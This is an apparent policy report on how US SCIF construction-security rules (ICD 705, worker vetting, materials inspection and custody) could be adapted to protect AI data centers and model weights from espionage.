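The rules come in three layers. ICD 705, a short directive that the director of national intelligence signed on 26 May 2010, sets the policy that agencies may process, store, use or discuss the most closely held intelligence only in an accredited SCIF. The second layer is two Intelligence Community Standards, one on physical and technical security and one on accreditation and sharing. The third, the Tech Spec, explains how to meet the standards, down to the spacing of the screws in a wall. It has grown over the years; the version after the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's 2017 edition, for example, added a pre-construction checklist. The latest public version is 1.5.1, from July 2021.

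The Intelligence Community wants uniform SCIFs so that agencies can use one another's. An agency therefore needs a waiver to build either below or above the standard. Requiring a waiver to exceed the standard probably helps control costs, and it makes it harder for an agency to reject other agencies' SCIFs as inadequate. The accrediting official can request a waiver, but only the head of the agency or one other named official can grant it. The agency must report each approved waiver within 30 days.

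An agency doesn't need a waiver if it provides the same level of protection by other means, such as unusual construction or extra guards. The accrediting official must confirm in writing that the substitute is at least as good. Substitutes aren't allowed for some items, including certain government-tested combination locks.

### From concept approval to accreditation

A typical project goes through six steps:

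1. The agency shows that it needs a SCIF. In the Navy, this "concept approval" certifies that there is a clear operational need and that no existing SCIF can meet it, according to a briefing from the Navy's construction command, NAVFAC (2022).
2. The agency names a site security manager, who drafts the construction security plan in consultation with the accrediting official.
3. The accrediting official approves the plan. Only then may the agency award the construction contract.
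4. The accrediting official approves the final design before construction starts.
5. The site security manager inspects the work periodically and reports any security violation or departure from the plan within three business days.
6. The accrediting official accredits the finished SCIF, sometimes on an interim basis first.

The early steps can overlap. *Concept to Clearance*, a presentation by staff of the engineering company AECOM (Brown, Ramirez and Bonham, 2026), puts the risk assessment, the start of the security plan and two checklists before concept approval. The Army Corps of Engineers' guidance to its own planners calls for the first paperwork as soon as someone authorizes the project, even where the SCIF is a small part of a larger building (USACE, 2015).

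Approving the plan before the contract lets the builder price the security measures into its bid. An owner who adds searches and escorts later will have to negotiate with a contractor who is already on site. The type of contract also affects how specific the plan can be. In a design-bid-build contract, the owner finishes the design before inviting bids, so the plan can refer to actual walls and cable routes. In a design-build contract, one firm designs and builds the facility, so the owner has to write the security requirements without a final design. A second Navy briefing, NAVFAC (2022), requires design-bid-build when the whole facility is a SCIF and prefers it for projects abroad. An AI company that starts pouring concrete while engineers are still designing the upper floors would also have to write its security requirements without a final design.

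Brown and colleagues advise architects to tell contractors to build to the drawings, not to "build to ICD 705." A drywall crew should not have to interpret a security rulebook. Buyers should not rely on a manufacturer's interpretation either. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that makers of prefabricated and modular units sometimes advertise them as ready for accreditation when they are not. Companies that buy modular data halls should be just as wary of labels such as "SCIF-grade."

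The reporting rule allows three business days, so if a crew departs from the plan on a Thursday, the accrediting official might not hear of it until the following Tuesday. By then the crew may have closed the wall. The rule creates a record, but somebody on site also needs the authority to stop the work and keep the wall open. A sensible owner would write that authority into the plan and the building contract.

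At the end of construction, the accrediting official can grant a SCIF abroad interim accreditation if it has passed its inspection but some documents are missing, or if the documents are complete but the final inspection has not happened. The second case seems riskier, because complete paperwork is weak evidence about what is inside a wall. Brown and colleagues place testing, computer installation and furniture delivery at the interim stage, so much new equipment may still be arriving. Final accreditation follows a last review, and periodic inspections continue after that.

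### Who does what

| Role | Main duties during construction |
|---|---|
| Accrediting official | Approves the design concept, security plan and final design; decides whether the site security manager's job is full-time; accredits the SCIF |
| Site security manager | Writes the plan; controls access to the site; inspects the work; records and reports departures from the plan |
| TEMPEST authority | Reviews the plans for unintended signals that could reveal data; recommends countermeasures to the accrediting official |
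| Construction surveillance technician | Watches uncleared workers; screens and inspects for planted devices; adds to the access controls |
| Cleared American guard | Screens people, vehicles and equipment at the gates, mainly on projects abroad; makes random checks of the site |

The TEMPEST authority is a certified specialist who gives advice but does not make the final decision. The specialist should review the plans early, and for projects abroad, designers must include any countermeasures from the start.

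Surveillance technicians need to understand both spying and construction. A guard may notice a stranger on site, but a technician should also notice an electrician running a conduit that serves no purpose. On projects abroad, technicians hold top secret clearances, and they clear and secure their areas before handing them over to the guards. The *SCIF Pre-Construction Checklist* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) specifies that an ordinary cleared escort cannot replace a technician unless the escort has the same training and experience.

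The form also bars the general contractor from employing the site security manager, the surveillance technicians or the cleared American guards. A builder loses money when an inspector stops a concrete pour, and an inspector on the builder's payroll would feel pressure to let it go ahead. This rule is one of the easiest for an AI company to adopt, since it requires only a separate contract. The owner also wants the building finished, however, and may still put pressure on inspectors. In Moscow, the Americans' own concern about the schedule weakened their inspections.

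Before construction, ODNI also asks for the estimated cost of the security staff, the source of funding, and the number of technicians the project will need at its busiest. A government owner that leaves these blank must say when it will provide the answers. The answers help show whether the budget covers the number of technicians the plan requires.

The accrediting official has a different conflict, because the person who approved the plan also judges the finished building and may be slow to see a mistake in the plan. The separate approval for waivers is a partial check. A private company could go further and have the finished work reviewed by an outside engineer who had no part in approving the plan.

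### What the construction security plan contains

The official form for the plan has 17 headings, which Brown and colleagues list. In groups, they are:

| Group | Headings |
|---|---|
| Project details | Site security manager; statement of the construction project; existing SCIF identification; accrediting official or security authority; location of work; estimated start date; estimated completion date |
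| Surroundings and risks | Risk assessment; security in depth; adjacencies |
| Controls | Control of plans and documents; control of operations; procurement, shipping and storage of material; construction workers; site security; security administration |
| Recommended | Testing |

"Security in depth" means layers of protection outside the SCIF that increase the chance of detecting an intruder before they reach it. Examples include a guarded military base, a fenced compound with controlled gates, and an office area with its own alarms. The accrediting official may relax some construction requirements if these layers are good enough.

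"Adjacencies" are the rooms and neighbors around, above and below the SCIF. ODNI asks whether a foreign national working elsewhere in the building could touch any of the SCIF's walls, floors or ceilings. Someone on the far side of a wall may have months to work on it in private. A tenant in a shared data center or office tower rarely knows much about the people upstairs, so this question would be worth asking before signing a lease.

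Inside the United States, many site controls are optional. The manager may consider identity checks, random searches, vehicle inspections, barriers and signs listing forbidden items, but must record in the plan any that the project uses. During renovations, however, the owner must put up barriers that keep builders from reaching staff who are still working there or seeing what those staff are doing.

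On Navy projects, construction documents are not allowed to identify the location of a SCIF. With the site security manager's approval, a drawing can label the space "Secure Area" or "Controlled Area," according to NAVFAC. These labels hide less than neutral room names would, because someone who steals the drawings can see which rooms are worth studying.

### How the rules tighten with the threat

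Outside the United States, the strictness of the rules depends on the local technical threat, which is roughly how likely a host or rival is to use listening devices and similar equipment. The State Department rates this threat for each place on a classified list. If a city is not on the list, the builder uses the rating of the nearest listed city in the same country. If only the capital is listed, its rating applies to the whole country.

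These ratings put projects into three categories:

- Category I covers buildings that are highly vulnerable, in places with a critical or high technical threat.
- Category II covers less vulnerable buildings in places with a high threat.
- Category III covers places with a low or medium threat.

The rules also depend on who is in charge. The Tech Spec has one chapter for SCIFs abroad that are under a "chief of mission," usually an ambassador, and another for those that are not, such as SCIFs on many military bases.

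| | Inside the United States | Abroad, not under an ambassador | Abroad, under an ambassador |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security in depth | Optional | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Surveillance technicians | Only if the accrediting official directs | Required, unless top-secret-cleared contractors do the work; alternatives possible on US bases | Required, unless US citizens with top secret clearances do the work |
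| Site guards | Optional | Required; cleared American guards need at least a secret clearance | Required; cleared American guards need a top secret clearance |
| Perimeter walls | Often standard soundproof walls | Usually reinforced with metal mesh or plywood | Reinforced, in every category |
| Approval of the plan | Accrediting official | Accrediting official | Accrediting official and two State Department offices |

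The rules on workers' nationality and clearances become stricter abroad too, as do those on buying and moving materials.

The category affects what agencies may do inside the finished rooms. In Categories I and II, builders should avoid planning for "open storage," which means leaving secret material outside approved safes. In Category III, open storage is acceptable only with cleared Americans present around the clock. On sites outside an ambassador's authority, Category I rules out rooms approved only for temporary or daytime secret work.

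A search for hidden devices is mandatory in Category I for a new SCIF, or for a renovation that costs at least half as much as replacing the facility. In the other two categories, the accrediting official can usually decide whether to order a search. Without one, the project still needs a written strategy, based on a physical inspection, for dealing with technical security concerns.

### When someone must start watching the workers

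In a country with a low or medium technical threat, technicians must begin watching uncleared workers when construction of the SCIF starts or when crews start installing major utilities, whichever comes first. In a country with a high or critical technical threat, the start of work on public or administrative areas next to the SCIF can also trigger surveillance.

Utilities matter to construction security because pipes, conduits and power lines run from outside into the future SCIF and often go in before there is a room to protect. On new sites abroad that are not under an ambassador's authority, uncleared workers may install these lines, but someone must watch the points where they enter the SCIF's perimeter and be there when crews fill in the trenches.

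The rule about adjacent areas covers work that the first two triggers would miss. A crew building an embassy's waiting room could hide something in the wall between that room and the secure offices, weeks before anyone starts on those offices. The Tech Spec's chapter on SCIFs under an ambassador's authority doesn't list utilities as a trigger, but its general chapter on permanent SCIFs does, so a careful manager would also post technicians for utility work at an embassy.

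In a data center, the power and cooling connections go in early. A company that begins surveillance only when the server racks arrive would miss the construction of the utility trenches, the main conduits and most of the structure. Watching every hall from the first trench might be too expensive, but the company could watch a few places from the start, such as the rooms for encryption equipment and the points where outside lines enter.

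Technicians at the gate cannot see into a factory like the ones that cast the Moscow embassy's columns, so the rules on materials have to close this gap in site surveillance.

### Embassy construction after Moscow

Congress passed Public Law 100-204 in December 1987, eight months after the Senate intelligence committee recommended tearing down the new Moscow embassy. Section 160 of the law is the basis for the State Department's construction security certification. Under the Tech Spec, a SCIF project under an ambassador's authority may not begin construction until the department issues this certification.

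Requiring a certificate before construction reverses the order the Americans followed in Moscow. Before work starts, when the plan is still cheap to change, somebody has to explain how the project will stay secure. The certificate can't guarantee that the work will go as planned.

The certification is one of several approvals. An intelligence agency that wants a new or upgraded SCIF in an existing embassy building needs:

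- agreement from the embassy's counterintelligence working group;
- the ambassador's written approval;
- a preliminary survey, which the Bureau of Diplomatic Security must approve before the agency awards a construction contract;
- approval of the construction security plan by that bureau, the department's building office and the agency's own accrediting official;
- the construction security certification and a permit from the building office.

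The agency must also follow the Overseas Security Policy Board's standards, which the State Department publishes in its Foreign Affairs Handbook as 12 FAH-6. Where those standards conflict with the intelligence rules, the stricter rule applies. Only the Bureau of Diplomatic Security can grant an exception to the Board's standards, and it must do so before any construction starts.

The State Department and the intelligence agencies blamed each other for the bugging of the Moscow embassy, and these rules make it harder for either to ignore the other. The department can refuse to let an agency cut corners, and the agency's accrediting official can withhold accreditation if the department's builders want to hurry. The drawback is a long series of sign-offs, and the site security manager must still inspect the work throughout construction.

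If an embassy's threat rating rises after it opens, the agency and the embassy's security officer must survey the SCIF against the tougher standards and record where it falls short. Some shortcomings, such as too few guards, are easy to fix, but the agency can't retroactively monitor the workers who built the facility.

### The January 2025 memorandum

ICD 705 originally let agencies keep using old SCIFs under the standards in force at their last accreditation. The office of the director of national intelligence moved to end this with a memorandum on 15 January 2025. According to Brown and colleagues, the memorandum withdrew permission to reaccredit SCIFs under earlier standards, ordered a review of every SCIF by the end of 2025, and required upgrades to be finished by 31 December 2028. The memorandum does not appear to be public, so these details come from people who work in the industry.

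*Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher, 2026) gives the same deadline and says it also covers facilities for special access programs, which are secret programs with their own access rules. Fisher, who manages facility security at Honeywell Aerospace, says the change was made because China, Russia and others have become better at eavesdropping and theft.

It is less clear whether the government has also written new technical rules. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025), an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the largest overhaul of SCIF standards in 15 years. It reports that SCIFs now need more radio-frequency (RF) shielding built into the walls, ceilings and doors, and faster responses to RF incidents. It also describes new TEMPEST measures, including shielded cables, power-line filters and honeycomb steel panels on all sides.

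Other evidence points to stricter enforcement of existing rules. More than a year after the memorandum, Brown and colleagues were still directing builders to the 2021 Tech Spec. That version already provides for foil in the walls, treated windows and breaks in metal pipes where the TEMPEST authority recommends them, and it requires RF protection when that authority directs it. These measures could all seem new to an owner whose SCIF dates from before 2010. Stolley and colleagues also date ICD 705 to 2008, two years too early, and say contractors have four to five years to comply, which would run past the 2028 deadline. They may have seen guidance that is not public, but their account does not show that every SCIF now needs full shielding.

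Under the 2021 text, a specialist decides how much shielding a particular room needs. If shielding has become automatic, using ICD 705 as a model for an AI facility would cost far more, especially for a large data hall. A company should get the current requirements from a government sponsor before pricing the work.

### Costs, delays and compliance

Fisher says that an ICD 705 facility costs several times as much as ordinary office space, and that prices for materials and skilled labor have risen. He writes that most companies spent much of 2025 deciding which secure areas to keep. He counts more than 10,000 secure areas in American private firms, but that total includes the more common rooms for ordinary defense secrets, so it does not show how many SCIFs need work.

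Stolley and colleagues expect delays in the supply of vault doors, special seals and foil barriers, and report that accreditation typically takes 12 to 18 months and may take longer as demand rises. If that holds, an owner who wants a rebuilt SCIF accredited by the end of 2028 would have to start the accreditation process between the middle and the end of 2027. Upgrading an old SCIF can cost more than rebuilding it, and the staff have to work somewhere else in the meantime. Stolley and colleagues are real-estate lawyers who advise clients on this market, so they have some reason to stress the urgency, though none of these problems sounds far-fetched.

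Small firms may find the expense hardest to bear. AFCEA, an association of defense and intelligence professionals, complains that agencies have turned ICD 705 from a way of managing risk into "pure compliance," which adds cost and keeps smaller companies out of government work. INSA, an intelligence industry group, has proposed shared SCIFs modeled on WeWork's rented offices. Sharing would spread the cost, but people from several companies who don't know each other would work in the same secure space.

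AFCEA's members pay for these rules, so its complaint is not neutral evidence, and it does not prove that the rules fail. Its underlying worry is still reasonable, because an agency short of time will tend to check what it can measure. An official can verify that a wall has three layers of wallboard much more easily than they can judge whether a surveillance technician was paying attention while the crew put them up.

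The National Counterintelligence and Security Center manages an inventory of SCIFs and receives every approved waiver, so it could compare how often agencies depart from the standards. Those records would not include departures that nobody noticed or reported. To find those, an auditor would have to open some walls in a sample of finished SCIFs and compare what is inside with the approved drawings.

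## Vetting the companies and workers who build

A US agency that builds a SCIF knows from the start that it will occupy the rooms, so it can decide who may work on them. AI developers often join a project later. Work on OpenAI's best-known campus, in Abilene, Texas, began in 2024 under the developer Crusoe, before OpenAI and Oracle announced their involvement (TIME, 2026). OpenAI may already have been in talks by then.

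### Who is on the site

The developer of a data center finds the land, power and money and manages the project. It hires a general contractor, which hires and coordinates trades such as concrete crews, electricians, pipefitters and controls technicians. DPR Construction is one of the lead contractors in Abilene. Trade firms often take on smaller subcontractors or agency workers when they are short of staff, and equipment makers send their own technicians to install and start up generators, chillers and racks.

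The company that will use the building may be two steps removed from the vetting. In Abilene, Crusoe builds the facility, Oracle owns the computers and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks data centers. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) reports that a different company, Vantage, is the developer of a second OpenAI site 20 kilometers away. OpenAI therefore depends on two developers to vet builders in the same labor market, and some electricians may well work on both sites.

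Crusoe had just over 1,000 construction workers in Abilene in January 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). Construction Owners later reported about 6,000, and w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* quotes Crusoe thanking 7,000 workers who came every day. TBPN Digest's *Inside Stargate* (2025), a summary of a Bloomberg report, says Crusoe brought in workers from across the country because Abilene could not supply enough. Future sites may need even more workers. OpenAI has estimated that a five-gigawatt campus would create 14,000 construction jobs.

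Estimates of the permanent staff in Abilene range from about 300 to 357. A company that screened only those people would miss roughly 95 percent of the people with physical access. Turnover among the builders would make that share even higher.

### Renting a building that someone else started

A data center can also change users before it is finished. According to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026), Crusoe planned an expansion of the Abilene campus for OpenAI and Oracle, but Microsoft acquired it after Nvidia and Meta reportedly took an interest. A developer in that position cannot know whose vetting rules to follow.

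A tenant that signs late in construction can still negotiate over the remaining work. It can send its own inspectors, approve the fit-out firms and refuse to move in until it has seen certain records. For finished work, it has to rely on records of who worked where and what the walls and floors looked like before crews closed them. On SCIF projects abroad, the site security manager must keep a list of every worker, which goes into the facility's permanent files. A commercial developer could keep the same list for future tenants. This would cost little during construction, but reconstructing the list later from the payrolls of many small firms would be nearly impossible.

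Strangers keep entering a shared data center after construction ends. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) describes American and Chinese companies renting space in the same building, sometimes one rack apart. Short-term local contractors often swap the servers, and landlords rarely disclose who else is on the floor. A neighboring tenant or a technician with regular access could plant a device or replace a part. The risk is greatest in Southeast Asia, where companies from both countries are competing for scarce space.

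Shah and Feldman describe what a neighbor in a shared facility could do, but cite no case of it happening. Shared facilities hold only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity, and a campus built for one AI company doesn't have this problem. The risk matters more when a developer rents a few racks abroad to serve customers there, because the model's weights have to be on those machines too.

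Tenants can't expect much help from regulators. A January 2025 US rule would have required companies to keep model weights on separate servers from other companies' data, but Shah and Feldman consider it effectively dead. A tenant can ask for the names of its neighbors, notice of new ones, and the right to use its own technicians. Other customers may have confidentiality clauses that stop the landlord from identifying them. In that case, renting a whole building is safer.

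### Nationality, clearances and escorts for SCIFs

Inside the United States, the rules for SCIF builders are fairly mild. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's Tech Spec says that US companies using US citizens should do the design and construction, though they may also use "US persons," including permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum. If any non-citizens work on the project, the accrediting official must make sure that extra safeguards are in place, and the construction security plan must record them. The general rules don't require workers to have a security clearance.

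Abroad, the rules depend on the task and the local threat. These apply to SCIFs outside an ambassador's authority:

| Work | Who may do it |
|---|---|
| Any work | Nobody from a country that the State Department rates as a critical technical threat or lists as prohibited |
| General construction | US citizens and US firms; on military bases the accrediting official may allow foreign workers, with safeguards |
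| Finish work, low or medium threat | Americans with secret clearances |
| Finish work, high or critical threat | Americans with top secret clearances |
| Renovating an existing SCIF | Workers with top secret clearances, or workers with secret clearances whom they escort |

Finish work means closing up walls, taping wallboard, fitting trim and floorboards, and painting. Even a painter may warrant a top secret clearance, because the finishing crews are the last people to see inside a wall. They could hide a device there or cover up one that somebody else had left.

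Uncleared workers abroad must give their address, date of birth and proof of citizenship, along with fingerprints if local law allows. If they aren't US citizens, the security manager also has their names checked against police files and CIA records. Everyone gets a security briefing before first entering the site. If a worker leaves under unusual circumstances, the manager must report it so that someone can consider whether a spy was involved. This rule would cover a case like that of the émigré engineer who vanished after working on the Moscow embassy's design, but the report would come after he had already seen the drawings.

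The site security manager decides how many escorts a project needs, and escorting continues after the walls are finished. Bonham and Brown explain in *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire* that while furniture and computers are being installed under an interim accreditation, everyone who enters must either hold the right clearance and program access or be escorted the whole time. This makes small repairs awkward, because even a plumber returning to fix a leak needs an escort.

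According to RAND, an AI company's builders can get security clearances only if a government agency sponsors them and their duties require access to classified information. Work on a purely commercial data center doesn't require such access, so the owner has to rely on private checks.

### Checking the companies

WilmerHale advises developers to find out who ultimately owns or controls each vendor. Even a drywall firm in Texas may belong to a holding company whose main shareholder lives abroad. Somebody can also influence a firm without owning it, for example by lending it money or being its largest customer. US security reviewers assess all these ties together as foreign ownership, control or influence.

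Vetting gets harder further down the subcontracting chain. The construction of the German intelligence headquarters in Berlin involved about six subcontractors for every main contractor. A private owner usually has no contract with subcontractors, so Thiergart and colleagues want main contractors to pass security terms down to them, with checks that reach fourth- and fifth-tier suppliers. A building contract could, for example, bar subcontractors from starting work until the owner has their names, ownership details and lists of workers. WilmerHale also recommends that procurement contracts include a duty to report incidents and rights to audit, substitute and terminate.

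These clauses give the owner a remedy but little information about the firms. A four-person cabling firm will probably sign whatever the general contractor gives it. The right to remove a firm is also most useful at the start, because replacing the main electrical contractor halfway through could delay the project by months.

Secrecy agreements do not reliably keep information on site. Two electricians in Abilene had signed them and still told TIME, anonymously, about what they considered unusually lax safety practices. The public had good reason to hear about that, but a worker could just as easily describe the cable routes to someone else.

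### Checking the workers

A sensible owner first confirms that workers are who they claim to be, which can stop someone from using a borrowed name, then checks their employment history and any criminal record. Each worker gets a photo badge that expires and opens only the zones where they work, which can keep a roofer out of the encryption room. Workers who must enter a sensitive room but haven't passed the fuller checks need an escort who understands their trade.

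Some private organizations already screen people strictly without government clearances. IANA coordinates the internet's system of domain names, and its staff guard a cryptographic key that helps browsers and other software trust those names. IANA's *KSK Personnel Security Policy v3.7* lists convictions that disqualify people from working near the key. The list includes perjury or willful tax fraud in the past five years, and any past conviction for computer crime or a crime involving force. An AI company could use a similar list for a few roles. Applied to everyone on a building site, it would exclude many people who committed an offense decades ago, and a trained spy with no convictions would still pass.

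Owners could also adapt existing construction-site checks for security. Oracle (2026) says that it does not allow unlicensed people to do work that legally requires a license. It also says that its partners have carried out more than 14,000 safety inspections in Abilene, though that count doesn't show how careful the inspections were. Safety inspectors already walk through half-built rooms, so with some training they could report a conduit that isn't on the drawings.

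### The SL5 sensitivity levels

The SL5 task force, the group behind the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, has produced the most detailed private vetting scheme. The scheme gives every position in an AI company one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the model weights. People at every level fill in a "Private SF-86," modeled on the long questionnaire the US government uses for security clearances. The company checks the answers against sources that a private employer may lawfully use.

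| Level | Additional checks | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Standard secrecy agreement; acceptance of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the person and their references | Report travel; share control of critical operations with a second person |
| SenL-5 | The same interviews; intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the company |

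Only people at SenL-5 may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present. Someone at SenL-5 must accompany everyone else, including outside technicians and staff at SenL-4. This could become expensive in a large hall. If ten technicians replaced parts in different aisles every day, the company might need ten of its most trusted employees to watch them.

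The levels depend on access to models and critical systems, so they suit someone who looks after model weights better than an electrician who leaves before any model arrives. The task force also wants new checks every 13 months at SenL-5 and every 18 months at SenL-1, but most trades will have finished their part of a building before the first recheck is due.

Thiergart and colleagues admit that private vetting is "inherently limited." They write that companies may need government help against the most capable states, through classified contracts, shared information or new laws. They also leave open how to screen people who aren't US citizens to an equivalent standard.

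### What a clean record does not show

Vetting relies on records of the past, so it can't detect later attempts to recruit a worker. An honest worker may fall into debt after the check, or a foreign intelligence service may threaten a relative abroad. Government vetting has the same weakness. According to *PV Basics Fact Sheet*, a US government summary, federal vetting considers whether a person demonstrates loyalty to the United States, but investigators can only infer loyalty from what someone has said and done.

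Spies are also so rare that even a good background check produces mostly false alarms. Suppose two of 7,000 workers are spies, and a check catches one of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. The security team would have a list of 141 people, 140 of them innocent, and the second spy would still be on site.

Vetting still makes an intelligence service's job harder. The service can't use someone with a false name or obvious ties to it, so it must recruit a worker who has already passed or prepare a person with a convincing history. Either takes time, and a data center may be built in only two years. The list of vetted workers also helps investigators if someone finds a device later. But vetting workers on site doesn't protect against tampering with equipment elsewhere, which is probably how the Soviets bugged typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow.

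### Labor shortages and the law

Crusoe was already recruiting nationwide, and every extra check slows hiring. An electrician in Abilene who doesn't want to wait three weeks for approval can drive 20 kilometers to the next site. An owner could pay workers while they wait or let them start in less sensitive zones. But a foreman under pressure will be tempted to lend someone a badge, so the strictest rules may protect a site less than moderate rules that people follow.

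State law limits what employers may do with background checks. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes a California law that applies when an employer pays another company to investigate someone. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. A counterintelligence specialist told the US Senate that companies can't run proper foreign-influence checks if they have to show candidates the results. But someone who has lost a job over a namesake's criminal record needs to see the report to correct it. California law may not cover a worker hired in Texas, so a company with several sites could face different rules at each.

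A presidential memorandum of June 2026 offers AI companies government help with vetting. Just Security suggests that agencies could keep the sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation. This would avoid much of the disclosure problem, but a rejected worker might never learn why. The offer is made to AI companies, and it is unclear whether it would cover a subcontractor's pipefitters.

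Discrimination law is probably the largest obstacle to copying the SCIF rules. US immigration law generally forbids employers from preferring citizens over refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A SCIF project may have such a requirement, but a private data center usually doesn't. A data center owner that told contractors to send only citizens could expose both itself and the contractors to legal claims.

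A US export-control rule on defense technology suggests a better approach. Under this rule, nationality alone does not bar an employee from access. Companies can instead look for "substantive contacts," such as regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents, or business ties there. These questions still burden immigrants more. A welder who visits her parents in China every year, for example, would have to explain those trips. Just Security recommends matching the depth of vetting to the harm a person's access could cause, so that most people face only light checks.

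### Checking a few rooms in a few weeks

An owner can apply the same idea to a building site by concentrating on the places and times that matter most. A campus might have 6,000 workers on site for two years, or about 500 working days. The owner picks four rooms: the encryption room, the chamber where outside lines enter, the control room and a meeting room for senior staff. Each room has three sensitive two-week periods, when crews install pipes and conduits, when they close the walls and ceiling, and when the equipment arrives.

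The plan could work like this:

1. Everyone on site passes an identity check and gets a badge for particular zones.
2. Before work on the four rooms begins, subcontractors name the people who will do it. The owner traces who owns those firms and interviews the workers.
3. During the sensitive periods, only named workers enter, and trained observers watch them and photograph each wall before it closes.
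4. Between those periods the rooms stay locked. If anyone reopens a wall, the same rules apply again.

On their own embassy site in Washington, the Soviets used about 30 watchers for every 100 workers. At that ratio, if 12 people work in each room at a time, the owner needs four watchers per room for 30 working days, or 480 watcher-days across four rooms. Covering the whole campus would take 1,800 watchers and 900,000 watcher-days. Interviewing 60 named workers, including replacements, for ten hours each would take 600 hours, compared with 60,000 hours for all 6,000. Intrusive questions are also easier to justify to 60 people with an unusual job than to every laborer on the site.

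The plan weakens secrecy because the extra guards reveal which rooms matter. A spy might then work from the room next door or the floor above. The owner should therefore have both sides of each wall, floor and ceiling watched, and occasionally apply the full rules to an ordinary room so that the pattern is harder to detect. A tenant who arrives late may have missed the first sensitive period, and would then have to open some walls or choose different rooms.

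The data halls don't fit this plan well, because they take up much of the campus and hundreds of people may work in them at once. The owner has to depend more on badges, random checks and close supervision there while the racks go in. Even then, an honest and fully vetted installer could connect a cooling unit that somebody had altered at the factory.

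## Checking materials and building equipment

On a SCIF project abroad, even wallboard and pipes must pass security checks before installation. The Tech Spec sets out these checks in its two chapters on overseas construction, and they apply inside the United States only if the accrediting official asks for them. According to Cushman & Wakefield, a property consultancy, a memorandum of 4 May 2026 removed a planning mechanism that many contractors had used to work toward the 2028 upgrade deadline but left the 2021 edition in force.

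### From order to installation

The rules allow an item to arrive as ordinary freight if people on site can check it for tampering. Any other item, including one the site lacks the equipment to inspect, must come from a trusted source and stay under watch all the way to the site. A project without an X-ray machine therefore has to ship more goods under guard.

| Step | Goods that inspectors can check | Goods that they can't check |
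|---|---|---|
| Buying in the United States | No security restrictions | Allowed, with secure transport to the site |
| Buying abroad | Unrestricted for projects under an ambassador; others need advance approval | Random choice from shop stock; only in exceptional cases under an ambassador |
| Transport | Ordinary freight | An escort, or a container that reveals tampering |
| Arrival | Inspection, then guarded storage | Guarded storage |

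Both chapters ban purchases from countries that the State Department rates as a critical technical threat or lists as prohibited. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center explains few of its rules, but most of the reasons are easy to infer.

When buying goods abroad that inspectors can't check, the buyer picks at random among the available suppliers, typically three or more. The buyer gives no advance notice, doesn't mention a SCIF, and takes the goods straight off the shelf. A supplier who knew the destination could set aside an altered item for that customer. Otherwise, an intelligence service has to alter ordinary stock without knowing who will buy it. If one of three shops had altered one in fifty of its locks, a buyer who picked a shop at random for each of ten locks would have about a 6 percent chance of getting an altered one. The center also warns against returning repeatedly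 to the same local suppliers, because hostile intelligence services could notice the pattern.

Random selection also protects materials that a builder orders for a whole building, most of which isn't a SCIF. In countries with a low or medium technical threat, cleared Americans may randomly select up to 35 percent of these general materials for the SCIF. Where the threat is higher, the limit is 25 percent. They can exceed the limit only if they can inspect each piece. They must make their selection as soon as the shipment arrives.

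If 25 percent of the wallboard is randomly selected for the SCIF, a single altered sheet has a one-in-four chance of ending up there. An attacker who alters ten sheets has a 94 percent chance of getting at least one in, but seven or eight will typically end up elsewhere, where an electrician might cut into one. Random selection makes an attack more expensive and easier to discover, but it doesn't reliably stop an attacker who has many devices.

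Inspection varies with the material. The checklist in ODNI's *IC Tech Specs for Const and Mgmt of SCIFs* calls for pouring sand and gravel through a mesh and occasionally checking for metal with a magnet. Inspectors test at least 10 percent of the reinforcing bars for internal voids, if necessary by destroying them. They also destroy a random 3 percent of the stonework used inside the building. Workers' toolboxes stay locked on site after inspection, so nobody can carry something in with the tools the next morning.

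These samples work best against an attacker who has altered many items. A 10 percent sample has a 10 percent chance of catching a single hollow bar, but about an 88 percent chance of catching at least one if there are twenty.

An inspection is useful only if nobody can reach the materials afterwards, so approved materials go into a secure storage area. This is typically a room with solid walls from floor slab to ceiling slab, a strong door and an approved lock. A locked, alarmed and monitored shipping container inside a secure perimeter is also acceptable. Americans with at least a Secret-level clearance control the area. Inspectors must check materials from any other stock before builders use them.

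### When custody breaks

The rules are strictest for goods that nobody can inspect. If an escort loses physical custody or sight of a shipment, the project must treat it as compromised. An unescorted container counts as compromised if its protective technology shows signs of tampering or if it departs unacceptably from the approved transport plan. Goods that are only suspected of being compromised must also stay out of the SCIF, because unbroken custody was the only evidence that they were safe.

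Rejecting a delivery would be hard for a data center that had waited two years for a large transformer. The project manager would be tempted to decide that an unexplained overnight stop was probably harmless. An owner who adopts these rules should therefore decide before the equipment ships who can reject it, and arrange access to a spare.

Commercial freight is much less secure. CargoNet, a company that tracks freight crime, recorded 3,625 incidents in the United States and Canada in 2024, 27 percent more than the year before. It reported that thieves were turning toward copper products and electronics. Some thieves pose as legitimate trucking companies and collect the load with false papers.

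These figures cover all kinds of freight, so they don't show how well data-center suppliers guard their goods. Stealing a load also takes much less skill than planting a device. But anyone who can collect a load of cable with false papers could keep it overnight and deliver it the next morning. The owner would notice missing cable, but perhaps not a late delivery. Theft can also undo careful purchasing, because a contractor who has lost a week's supply of cable will be tempted to buy more from whoever has it in stock.

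### Why factory-made parts are harder to check

Sand shouldn't contain electronics, so any that an inspector finds are suspicious. A finished cooling unit is harder to check because it legitimately contains circuit boards, metal, wiring and closed spaces. An inspector has to know what each part is for, and can't cut the unit open without destroying it.

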